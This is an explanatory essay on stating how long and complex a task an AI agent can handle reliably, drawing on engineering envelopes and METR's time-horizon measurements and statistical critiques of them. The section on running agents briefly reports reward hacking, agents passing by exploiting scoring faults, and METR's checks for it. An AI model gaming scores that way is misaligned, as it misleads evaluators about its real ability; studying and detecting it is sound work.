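# Documenting the Task Length and Complexity at Which an AI Model Stays Reliable

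## What an operating envelope is and what it would mean for an AI model

A system's operating envelope is the stated range of conditions in which tests have shown it to be reliable. Engineers have long published limits on speed and load for aircraft, and on voltage and current for power transistors. Makers of automated vehicles describe the roads and weather the vehicles are built for. Language models now carry out long tasks on computers, such as finding and fixing a bug in a large program. An operating envelope for a language model would state how long and complex a task can be before the model stops being reliable.

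### The flight envelope

An aircraft's flight envelope limits two quantities together, airspeed and load factor. Load factor, written n, is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight. It is 1 in steady level flight and 2 in a level turn banked at 60 degrees. Embry-Riddle's *Flight Maneuvers & Gusts*, a chapter of an aeronautics textbook, plots n against airspeed V in a V–n diagram. The area inside the diagram's edges contains the combinations of airspeed and load factor at which the aircraft can fly without stalling or breaking.

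The left edge is aerodynamic. A wing can produce only so much lift at a given speed, and a pilot who demands more makes it stall. The stall speed rises with the square root of the load factor:

V_stall(n) = √n × V_stall(1)

The top and bottom edges are structural limits. For large airliners they usually lie at +2.5 and about −1. The right edge is a speed that the pilot must never exceed, because flying faster may damage the airframe or make the pilot lose control. The left and top edges meet at the maneuvering speed. Big Bend Community College gives training figures for an aircraft with a load limit of 4.4 and a maneuvering speed of 134 knots. By the formula, that aircraft stalls in level flight at about 64 knots. If the pilot pulls back hard at 120 knots, the wing stalls before the load reaches 4.4, but at 150 knots the same pull can damage the structure.

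Gusts also load the wing, whatever the pilot does, so designers draw a second envelope for them. The extra load from an upward gust grows in proportion to airspeed, so each gust strength is a straight line on the diagram. In the Embry-Riddle chapter's simplified scheme, designers assume a gust of 66 feet per second at the aircraft's rough-air speed, 50 at cruising speed and 25 at maximum dive speed, all below 20,000 feet. These figures come from statistics on atmospheric turbulence, so an envelope depends on a description of the aircraft's surroundings as well as on tests of the aircraft.

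Each of these limits is set below the point of collapse. The US Code of Federal Regulations, in *Strength and deformation* (2010), distinguishes limit load from ultimate load, which is normally 1.5 times as large. The structure must carry limit load without harmful permanent bending and hold ultimate load for at least three seconds without failing. An airliner with a limit load factor of 2.5 thus has an ultimate load factor of 3.75. Pilots are not meant to use the margin between the two. The pilots' association AOPA explains in its teaching material that the margin is for loads higher than normal operation should bring, and that an aircraft flown past its limit may return with twisted or bent parts.

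Several rules turn the diagram's limits into limits that pilots must follow. *Flight maneuvering envelope*, in the same Code of Federal Regulations, requires adequate strength at every combination of speed and load on and within the boundary. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), the manufacturer must then set operating load limits no higher than the diagram's. *Operating limitations* (2014) requires the flight manual to list speeds, load factors, weights, the minimum crew, the approved kinds of operation, and the extremes of temperature and altitude. The manual must also state that nobody may deliberately exceed the maximum operating speed, except with authorization for flight tests or pilot training. *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* prohibits anyone from operating a civil aircraft without complying with the manual's limitations.

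This envelope plots speed against load, so it leaves out the order and timing of the pilot's control inputs, which also matter. After the destruction of American Airlines Flight 587, US regulators required the manual to warn that rapid, large, alternating control inputs may cause structural failure at any speed, including below the maneuvering speed. Many people had thought that no movement of the controls could break an aircraft flying below that speed.

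### The safe operating area of a transistor

A power transistor uses a small electrical signal to control a large current. onsemi's data sheet *Complementary Silicon Plastic Power Transistors* (2026) gives maximum ratings of 60 volts, 10 amperes and 75 watts for one pair of these parts. A circuit designer cannot use the maximum voltage and current together, because 60 volts at 10 amperes is 600 watts, eight times the permitted power. The data sheet therefore includes a chart of current against voltage, on which the region under the curves is the safe operating area.

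Each section of the border has its own physical cause. At high current and low voltage, the limit comes from the fine wires that connect the silicon to the terminals. As the voltage rises, the limit becomes the temperature of the silicon, which may not exceed 150°C. Each watt raises the silicon 1.67°C above the temperature of the case, so a device with its case at 25°C reaches the limit at about 75 watts. At still higher voltages, the limit comes from second breakdown, in which current concentrates in one small spot, heats it and can short-circuit the device.

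How much load the transistor can safely handle depends on its temperature and on how long the load lasts. The power rating falls by 0.6 watts for each degree the case is above 25°C, leaving 30 watts at 100°C. The data sheet also has separate curves for continuous current and for pulses of 5 milliseconds, 1 millisecond and 100 microseconds. The safe zone is larger for short pulses, according to AtlanticOER's textbook chapter *Power Transistor Data Sheet Interpretation*.

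Calculation gives only part of the border. In *Understanding MOSFET Data Sheets, Part 2* (2015), Brett Barr of Texas Instruments discusses a related type of transistor, which in one region can heat itself until it fails. Barr writes that the slope of the border there can be known only by measuring it. Texas Instruments finds the line at which sample parts fail, then lowers it by 30 to 40%, depending on how much the parts vary. Barr has seen other vendors publish the failure points themselves as the guaranteed limit, and there is no industry standard for which to use. Two data sheets could therefore show the same curve but give the buyer quite different safety margins.

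### The operational design domain of an automated vehicle

For automated vehicles, which have no equivalent of the V–n diagram, makers describe an operational design domain. This is the set of conditions under which they designed the vehicle to work, such as road type, geographic area, weather, time of day, speed and traffic. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) explains the term with the example of a system that is safe on a highway in clear weather but may not be safe on city streets or in a storm.

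The maker first lists the conditions, then tests the vehicle in scenarios drawn from them. On the road, some vehicles also check whether the conditions still hold and change their behavior when they don't, for instance by switching off automated lane changes in heavy traffic. When Waymo began offering driverless taxi rides in 2020, it confined them to certain areas.

This kind of envelope is looser because several of its axes are categories rather than quantities, and no formula predicts how drizzle, dusk and roadworks will together affect the vehicle. It also describes what the designers intended, so evidence that the vehicle works throughout the domain has to come separately.

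### Six conditions that make an envelope work

The operating envelopes of the aircraft and the transistor are usable because they meet six conditions. An AI model's envelope would have to meet the same conditions or some substitute for them.

1. The envelope has a few measurable axes. Speed and load, or current and voltage, capture most of what decides between safety and failure, and two people who measure them get the same answer.
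2. Behavior is smooth between test points. Stall speed follows a square root and gust load a straight line, so engineers can test some combinations and trust the ones in between. That trust has to be earned: US rules accept structural analysis in place of a test only for structures of a kind on which experience has shown the method to be reliable.
3. Engineers know the cause of failure at the edge. Most wings that fail under test do so because the upper skin buckles under compression, and a designer who knows this can see which changes to a wing would move the limit.
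4. A safety margin separates the published limit from the point of failure.
5. An instrument shows the operator where the system is within its envelope. A red line on the airspeed indicator marks the speed never to exceed, and a yellow arc below it marks speeds for smooth air only.
6. Somebody has a duty to stay inside. For an aircraft that is the pilot, by law. For a transistor it is the circuit designer, and onsemi puts the work of validating every operating parameter on the customer's own technical experts.

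The automated vehicle meets the first four conditions only in part, but its operational design domain is still useful, largely because it meets the last two. Its sensors can serve as the instrument, and its software or its operator can refuse a trip. An envelope for a language model might also be useful with some of the six conditions missing, though that would depend a good deal on which ones.

### Agents, runs and success rates

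A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To carry out a task such as repairing a program, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and manages its steps. The scaffold sends the model a description of the task and a list of tools, such as one that opens files and one that runs commands. When the model writes a request to open a file, the scaffold opens it and adds the contents to the text the model reads next. The model then requests a change to the program, followed by a test of that change. The cycle repeats until the model reports that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. A model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps like this is called an agent.

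A run is one complete attempt at a task. Two runs of the same task can end differently, because the model's output usually involves some random choice and an early difference can change the later steps. Developers therefore report a success rate, which is the share of runs that end in a correct result by a stated test. The rate applies to a model and its scaffold together, just as an aircraft's V–n diagram strictly applies to only one weight. A better search tool or a larger budget can raise the rate with no change to the model.

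### The form of an envelope statement

With these terms, an envelope for an AI model takes the form of a claim with six blanks:

An operating envelope for an AI model would be a claim, made with confidence c, that model M in setup S succeeds in at least a share p of runs on tasks of kind K that take a skilled person up to time L.

The task length L is the time a person takes to complete the task, not the time the AI spends on it. Researchers who test agents define a model's time horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level, such as 50%.

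With invented figures, the statement might read: "Model X, with a file editor, a command line and a budget of $20 per run, repairing faults in Python programs that already have automated tests, where a skilled programmer would need up to 30 minutes, succeeds in at least 95% of runs, with 90% confidence." The 95% is a minimum success rate, so it allows up to one failure in twenty inside the envelope, whereas an aircraft's structure must hold at every point inside its envelope. The 90% confidence means that a developer who set limits by this method many times would overstate the success rate in no more than about one case in ten.

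An envelope statement that users can rely on would have to give a success rate that holds at every task length up to L, because the average can be high even if the agent often fails at the longest tasks. Suppose that 90 of 100 test tasks take five minutes and the agent succeeds at 99% of them, while the other ten take 30 minutes and it succeeds at 60%. The average is 95.1%, so a developer could publish the statement above, but a user who brought only half-hour tasks would see four runs in ten fail. The aircraft rule avoids this problem by requiring strength at each combination on and within the boundary.

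The same form could include a margin. If the 95% point in testing were 45 minutes, the developer could publish 30, a cut of one third, which is within the range Barr describes for transistors. But Texas Instruments bases its cut on how much its parts vary, and without a comparable measurement, a developer's choice of one third would be a guess.

### Earlier proposals for AI systems

In a 2023 paper for Trail of Bits, a security firm in New York, Heidy Khlaaf proposed giving AI systems, including language models, an operating envelope by extending to them the operational design domains used for vehicles. Khlaaf argues that most existing audits examine a system's general properties without asking where people will use it. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses, and therefore so many possible risks, that this kind of assessment is intractable. Aviation authorities certify a particular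 design against particular requirements, rather than a "generic" vehicle for all purposes, and Khlaaf would have assessors treat each intended use of a model the same way.

The proposed domain has five categories: the application (17 fields, from law to human health), the people involved, the "vector" or part of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. An assessor goes through all five, writes down each hazard that their combination suggests, and rates it for severity and frequency. In one worked example, a skin-cancer classifier is used on patients whose skin tone was not properly represented in its training data, and the hazard is rated critical in severity and probable in frequency. The developer then makes changes, and the assessor rates the hazard again.

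This is a careful method for finding hazards, but it does not set a limit the way a flight manual does. None of the five categories covers the length or difficulty of a task, no axis has a number, and Khlaaf says determining how likely a harm is lies "beyond the scope of this paper".

The reason for that last omission is also an argument against envelope statements. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails systematically, because a design fault produces the same error whenever the circumstances that trigger it arise. Machine learning adds a further problem, since a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. If Khlaaf is right, a success rate depends as much on the mix of tasks in the test as on the model. An envelope statement can account for this only if it defines its kind of task narrowly enough that the tasks in use resemble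 those in the test.

Two shorter pieces of guidance have a similar limit. They would help a developer decide which conditions to write down, but neither supplies a scale for how much work a system can take on before it becomes unreliable. Human completion time would have to provide that scale. The Alan Turing Institute's *Safety Envelope Testing* describes how to define the operational design domain, build test scenarios that approach and cross its boundaries, and measure how performance degrades. It notes that complete coverage of the boundary is hard to achieve, that results may not carry over to novel scenarios, and that the threshold for "safe" depends on how much risk a given field tolerates. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, written for healthcare, advises designers to bound the situations in which clinicians will use a system, based on how hospital work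 happens rather than how the procedures describe it. An autonomous infusion pump, for example, will need a nurse when a patient unexpectedly deteriorates.

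## Measuring task length and reading off a time horizon

To set the longest task length L in an envelope statement, a developer has to measure how long tasks are and find the length at which the success rate drops too low. METR, a research nonprofit, developed the best-known method for doing both. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of software tasks, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and calculated the task length at which each agent succeeded half the time. METR has since applied the method to dozens of models.

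### What counts as one task

METR's first task suite contained 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software problems that take people between 1 minute and 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each. The other 66 were new and covered single steps in a developer's work, lasting between 1 and 30 seconds.

One of the shortest tasks is to pick out the shell script from four file names, which takes a person three seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine. Writing a script to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes, because the programmer has to infer the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. Software scores every attempt at these tasks,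 so METR can use only tasks with a clear success test. Agents do worse on messier work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page with its running results, defines a task as a coherent unit of work that can't be trivially split into independent pieces. Solving a thousand one-hour math problems is therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Searching ten million words for one fact isn't a long task either, since many people could each search a part. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

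This rule prevents a developer from claiming a thousand-hour limit by stringing easy problems together. It also means a short limit can cover bulk work. An agent with a 30-minute limit could process 1,000 invoices that take a person two minutes each, although the whole job would take that person 33 hours. At a success rate of 95%, about 50 invoices would still be wrong.

The rule becomes harder to apply to very long tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) observes that nobody could usefully divide an hour of debugging among several people. The parts of an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, keep affecting one another, but a team can divide a month-long project fairly well. Projects of several years nearly always go to teams. Cotra, who works at METR, suspects that many big software projects are made up of tasks that each take a few weeks. If that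 were entirely true, an agent that was consistent at 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with other agents managing it.

Cotra doubts that this would fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring such projects by the calendar time a large team would need. Either way, an envelope that reached into weeks or months would depend heavily on how the scaffold divides the work, so the statement would have to describe that division too.

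### Timing skilled people

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks. They average about five years of relevant experience and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR asks them to work as fast as they can. For the first suite, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours.

These people know the field but not the particular project. A colleague on that project would remember earlier conversations and know the code and the team's unwritten habits. METR leaves this background out so that people and agents start with the same context. A two-hour task on its scale is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours.

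Kwa and colleagues compared how long contractors and maintainers took to fix a small set of issues from METR's own software projects. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times, but lower than the maintainers' times would have predicted.

This can mislead users of an envelope statement. A programmer who expects to fix a fault in familiar code in 30 minutes may assume that the task falls within a 30-minute limit. At the ratios Kwa and colleagues found, a contractor would need between two and a half and nine hours, which is far over the limit. The test was too small to establish the ratio precisely, but the error always makes tasks seem shorter than they are by the statement's measure, so users may rely on the model beyond its limit. An envelope statement should therefore define its "skilled person" as somebody new to the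 project.

METR then takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, which is the nth root of the product of all n times. If three people needed 20, 40 and 160 minutes, the geometric mean would be about 50 minutes, while the ordinary average would be 73. The geometric mean is less affected by one very slow person, and it suits times that differ by multiples rather than by a fixed number of minutes.

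### Running the agents and checking for cheating

METR first tries a new model on a small set of development tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six independent times on each task in a separate, larger set (Kwa and colleagues used eight runs in the original study). Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes.

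An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. Researchers call this a reward hack. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR also checks that the agent had enough tokens, since a run that stops because it ran out is little evidence of how difficult the task is. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks.

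Each run then counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets a threshold that represents human performance. Groups of similar tasks could dominate the result, so Kwa and colleagues weighted each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family. With this weighting, a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The testing software can also affect the measured horizon. In January 2026 METR moved from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes under Vivaria and 78 under Inspect, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 122 under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect. Most of this could be noise, but METR found that o3 and the older GPT-4o scored significantly better under Vivaria. On a newer set of tasks the differences almost disappeared.

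### Fitting the success curve

The runs give a success rate for each task, and METR fits a curve through those rates:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human completion time, S(t) is the probability of success, h is the 50% time horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the ratio t/h is 1, so S(t) is one half. The formula can also be written in terms of odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

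S/(1 − S) = (h/t)^b

The logarithm of the odds is therefore a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of human time. Logistic regression finds the line that fits best. METR adapted the idea from item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from the students' answers. METR instead uses human completion time as the measure of difficulty.

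Rearranging the formula gives the task length for any success probability p:

t_p = h × ((1 − p)/p)^(1/b)

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, makes a convenient example, though newer models have long passed its figures. On METR's 2025 suite its 50% horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. Its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, that links to METR's report on the model. At 80%, (1 − p)/p is one quarter, so:

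25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/b)

b = ln 4 / ln(137/25) ≈ 0.81

With h and b known, the curve gives a success rate for every task length:

| Human completion time | Predicted success rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 4 hours | 39% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Success declines gradually as tasks get longer, with each doubling of task length cutting the odds of success by about 43%. The limit depends mostly on how much failure the developer is willing to accept. For GPT-5, raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cuts the limit by more than four fifths. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to values of b between about 0.77 and 1. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

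Tasks of the same length can also have very different success rates, even when the average is 50%. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded on every run for about a third of these tasks, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the agent's chance of success on a particular two-hour task is often far from 50%, and running it again may not help. A developer who could tell in advance which tasks belong to which group could state a much more useful limit than the time horizon alone.

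*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to a collection of mathematical programming problems, describes the logistic curve as a convenient form rather than an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. An exponential curve fitted in the same study ranked the models in nearly the same order and gave horizons of similar size. The choice of curve therefore matters fairly little within the range of task lengths that researchers have tested. For longer tasks, however, a developer has neither data nor a known mechanism to rely on.

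The fit also has some problems for short tasks. Kwa and colleagues call it fairly good, but success rates jump between the single-step tasks, which take under a minute, and the HCAST tasks, which take over a minute. Those tasks come from different collections, so the jump may reflect a difference in the kind of work as well as in its length.

### Longer suites and longer horizons

In January 2026 METR replaced its first suite, Time Horizon 1, with Time Horizon 1.1. METR changed 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which brought the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Many of the changes fixed confusing instructions, faulty scoring or tasks that were easy to cheat on.

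METR then measured some of the same models again. These are their 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Time Horizon 1 | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

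After METR added tasks to its suite, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and GPT-4's fell by more than half, although neither model had changed. METR attributes the shifts mainly to the new tasks and to random noise, and notes that most of the new figures lie within the old confidence intervals. It also thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them. A horizon therefore depends on the task suite as well as the model. Since a change of suite can shift the figure by half, a developer who quotes a horizon without naming the suite omits information readers need to interpret it.

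Kwa and colleagues calculated the intervals by resampling their results 10,000 times. Each time, they drew task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families and runs within those tasks, and fitted the curve again. The interval contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows roughly how far the horizon might have moved if METR had used a different set of similar tasks. For GPT-5 on the newer suite, the interval runs from 117 minutes to eight hours. A developer who wanted to make an envelope statement with high confidence would start from the lower end rather than the central estimate of 214 minutes.

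Time horizons have grown quickly from one model to the next. Kwa and colleagues found that the longest horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with an interval of 166 to 240 days. With Time Horizon 1.1, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. Estimates from the first suite were 165 and 109 days for the same periods. A documented limit still applies to the model it was measured on, but it is a poor guide to the limit of a model released a year later.

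That growth soon left the suite with too few difficult tasks. In February 2026 METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval that Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and the agent solved 14 of them at least some of the time. When an agent fails so few tasks, the data barely constrain where the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), covering December to February, describes the suite as nearly saturated and says the method needs longer tasks.

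In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which changed its measurements. The mistake was in the regularization, a setting that penalizes extreme values in a fitted curve. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on November 20, 2026, presented new evaluations of public models. According to a news report by Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, METR added tasks with estimated lengths far beyond those in the original suite and some tests of judgment. Faisal, crediting the news outlet The Information, writes that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about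 a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A work week is around 40 hours, well beyond the old 16-hour ceiling. But that number doesn't belong in an envelope statement, because "can finish" doesn't specify how often the agent succeeds. The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is longer than the 89 days METR estimated in January, but progress hasn't necessarily slowed, because the two estimates use different tasks and models.

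### Errors in the human times

Measured human times are scarcest for the long tasks used to test the newest models. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. The first suite, which Time Horizon 1.1 extended, had fewer than half as many tasks of that length, but six of them had measured times. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November 2026 suite are estimates.

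Long tasks are expensive to time. METR typically collects about four attempts per task, so timing a single 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of professional work. The attempts for the entire first suite took 2,529 hours. Many attempts also fail. On the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, only 286 of 558 succeeded.

*BRIDGE* (2026) criticizes METR's method for needing a separate study of human times for each benchmark, and proposes predicting those times from the performance of models. This would be much cheaper, but it could build the models' strengths and weaknesses into the scale. Suppose a task takes a person ten minutes but most models fail it. A prediction based on those failures would rate the task as long. A user who relied on the ten-minute figure would wrongly place it within the range where models are reliable.

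Even the measured human times may be quite inaccurate, but METR's calculation treats each one as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzed METR's data and found that allowing for the uncertainty widens the confidence intervals by a modest 14%.

Errors that push all the times in the same direction have a larger effect. METR discards failed human attempts, and the people who failed would presumably have needed longer than those who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler accounted for these failures, the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. Which people METR happened to hire matters even more. An error as large as the typical spread between individuals would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so GPT-5's horizon of 137 minutes could be anywhere from 60 minutes to more than five hours.

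METR thinks its figures probably err in the other direction, overstating how long an expert would take, because professionals usually know the project they are working on. The correction for failed attempts still applies. Counting the failures gives a better estimate of how long a newcomer needs, while METR's remark concerns the difference between a newcomer and a colleague who already knows the project. A developer would have to choose either the newcomer or the colleague as the standard and then deal with the errors for that choice.

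The doubling time is much less affected by all this. It moved by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis, because if every human time is too short by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the ratio between an old model's horizon and a new one's stays the same. This helps forecasters, but not someone deciding whether to give an agent a three-hour task, because that decision depends on the absolute figure.

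An error that grows or shrinks with task length could also distort the trend. ErnestScribbler gives the example of stronger people attempting the harder tasks, which the available data could not rule out. Long tasks would then look shorter than they should, and so would the newest models' horizons.

Kwa and colleagues may have seen a similar effect when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults from open-source projects. Its time labels estimate how long each fix would take an engineer who has had a few hours to learn the code. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from 2024. They suggest the labels may understate a contractor's time most severely on the easier tasks.

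### Where length and difficulty part company

Even when measured perfectly, human time is only a proxy for how hard a task is for an agent. It is a good proxy on average, since Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in models' average success rates. But they also found that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models. METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 4 hours to 8.

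Nguyen and Fithian (2026), statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's results for 26 models on the 228 tasks of Time Horizon 1.1. They replaced the straight line in the logistic formula with a spline, a flexible curve made of smoothly joined pieces. Difficulty could rise or stay flat as human time increased, but it could not fall. All the models shared the same spline, so its shape shows how human time converts into difficulty for AI in general.

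In a fuller version, they gave each task a hidden difficulty that depended on the spline, the task's family, and a random amount specific to that task. They also accounted for how repeated runs by the same model on the same task tend to end the same way. To compare the versions, they split the data into five parts, fitted each version on four, and checked its predictions on the fifth. The spline versions predicted success better than METR's formula did.

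The fitted spline is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and close to a straight line elsewhere. A typical 30-minute task in this suite is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI model than a typical 2-minute one. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. They recommend reading time horizons alongside plots of difficulty against human time, particularly as researchers add longer tasks or apply the method to new fields.

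The flat stretch makes some time horizons hard to locate. To find a time horizon, METR draws a level line at a chosen success rate, such as 80%, and looks for the point where the success curve crosses it. If the curve is almost level there, a small error in the success rates moves the crossing point a long way. GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes lies in this stretch. The logistic formula gives GPT-5 a 97% chance of success on a 2-minute task and a 78% chance on a 30-minute task. If the two tasks are almost equally difficult, the real rates must be closer together, so the formula overestimates the rate on the 2-minute task, underestimates it on the 30-minute task, or does both.

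The steepness b is uncertain too. METR normally fits a separate value for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that one shared value predicted the results better on 11 of their 12 measures. Some of the apparent differences in steepness between models may therefore be noise. Since b determines how far the 80% horizon lies below the 50% horizon, a developer who derives a stricter limit from one model's own curve may be giving users a limit distorted by that noise. Checking the success rate directly on tasks near the proposed limit would be safer.

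## Why success falls as tasks get longer

The success curve shows how fast an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, but not why. A developer who knew the cause could justify a limit at lengths nobody has tested, as engineers do for aircraft using the square-root law for stall speed. The cause also determines whether a user can get around the limit by splitting a long task into shorter ones.

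### A constant hazard

The simplest explanation comes from Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of human completion time. Statisticians use the word hazard for the chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far. If the hazard is constant, success halves with each further stretch of a fixed length h:

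S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% time horizon h acts like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. An agent that can do a day's work is therefore less likely to finish a two-day task. In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance of completing Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both.

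A curve like this would arise if long tasks were chains of small steps and failing any one step meant failing the task. The size of the steps doesn't matter, since the formula gives the same success rate for one 60-minute task as for six 10-minute pieces that must all succeed. This explanation would also suggest that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

The formula has no separate setting for steepness, so the 50% horizon fixes all the others. For the 80% horizon:

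t_80 / h = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32

Measured ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon are smaller than 0.32. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. GPT-5's published horizons of 25 and 137 minutes give 0.18. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted logistic curves for the strongest models on both versions of METR's suite. The 15 fits imply ratios from 0.10, for Claude Opus 4.6, to 0.29, for GPT-5. The GPT-5 fit used the same suite that gave 0.18, so the fitting method clearly affects the ratio.

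A low ratio means that on short tasks success falls faster than a constant hazard predicts, and on long tasks it falls more slowly. Under a constant hazard with a half-life of 137 minutes, GPT-5 would succeed at 88% of 25-minute tasks and 9% of eight-hour tasks. The logistic curve gives 80% and 26%.

### A hazard that seems to fall

In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use for risks that change over time. It adds one number, k, to the constant-hazard formula:

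S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls as the task goes on when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. With k = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of one hour, success at two hours is 35%, compared with 25% when k is 1. If the curve is taken to describe a single run, an agent that has survived the first hour has a 70% chance of surviving the second.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For the people who attempted METR's tasks, k was about 0.37. Hamilton suggested that people who understand a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fail later, while models keep making random errors. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their k was no closer to the human value.

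These results changed Ord's mind. In a February 2026 post, *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord wrote that the hazard probably declines during a task, because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A falling hazard also fits the measured ratios, since k = 0.6 puts the 80% horizon at 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

Hamilton was more cautious. The Weibull curve fitted better for seven language models and METR's logistic curve for another seven, so the data did not favor either. The longer tasks in METR's suite also tend to be harder, so the effect of length can't be separated from that of difficulty in these data. Ord had already raised a related problem in a footnote to his first paper, where he noted that some tasks may be easier per minute than others.

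### How easy and hard tasks can mislead

An example shows why that footnote matters. Suppose that at every task length, half the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 50% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. These chances stay the same from hour to hour, so every task has a constant hazard.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
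|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

When easy and hard tasks are pooled, the hazard appears to fall by almost half over four hours because the hard tasks drop out of the successes. Easy tasks account for 64% of the successes at one hour and 91% at four. Pooling also lowers the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, which here is 36 minutes to two hours and 15 minutes, or 0.27.

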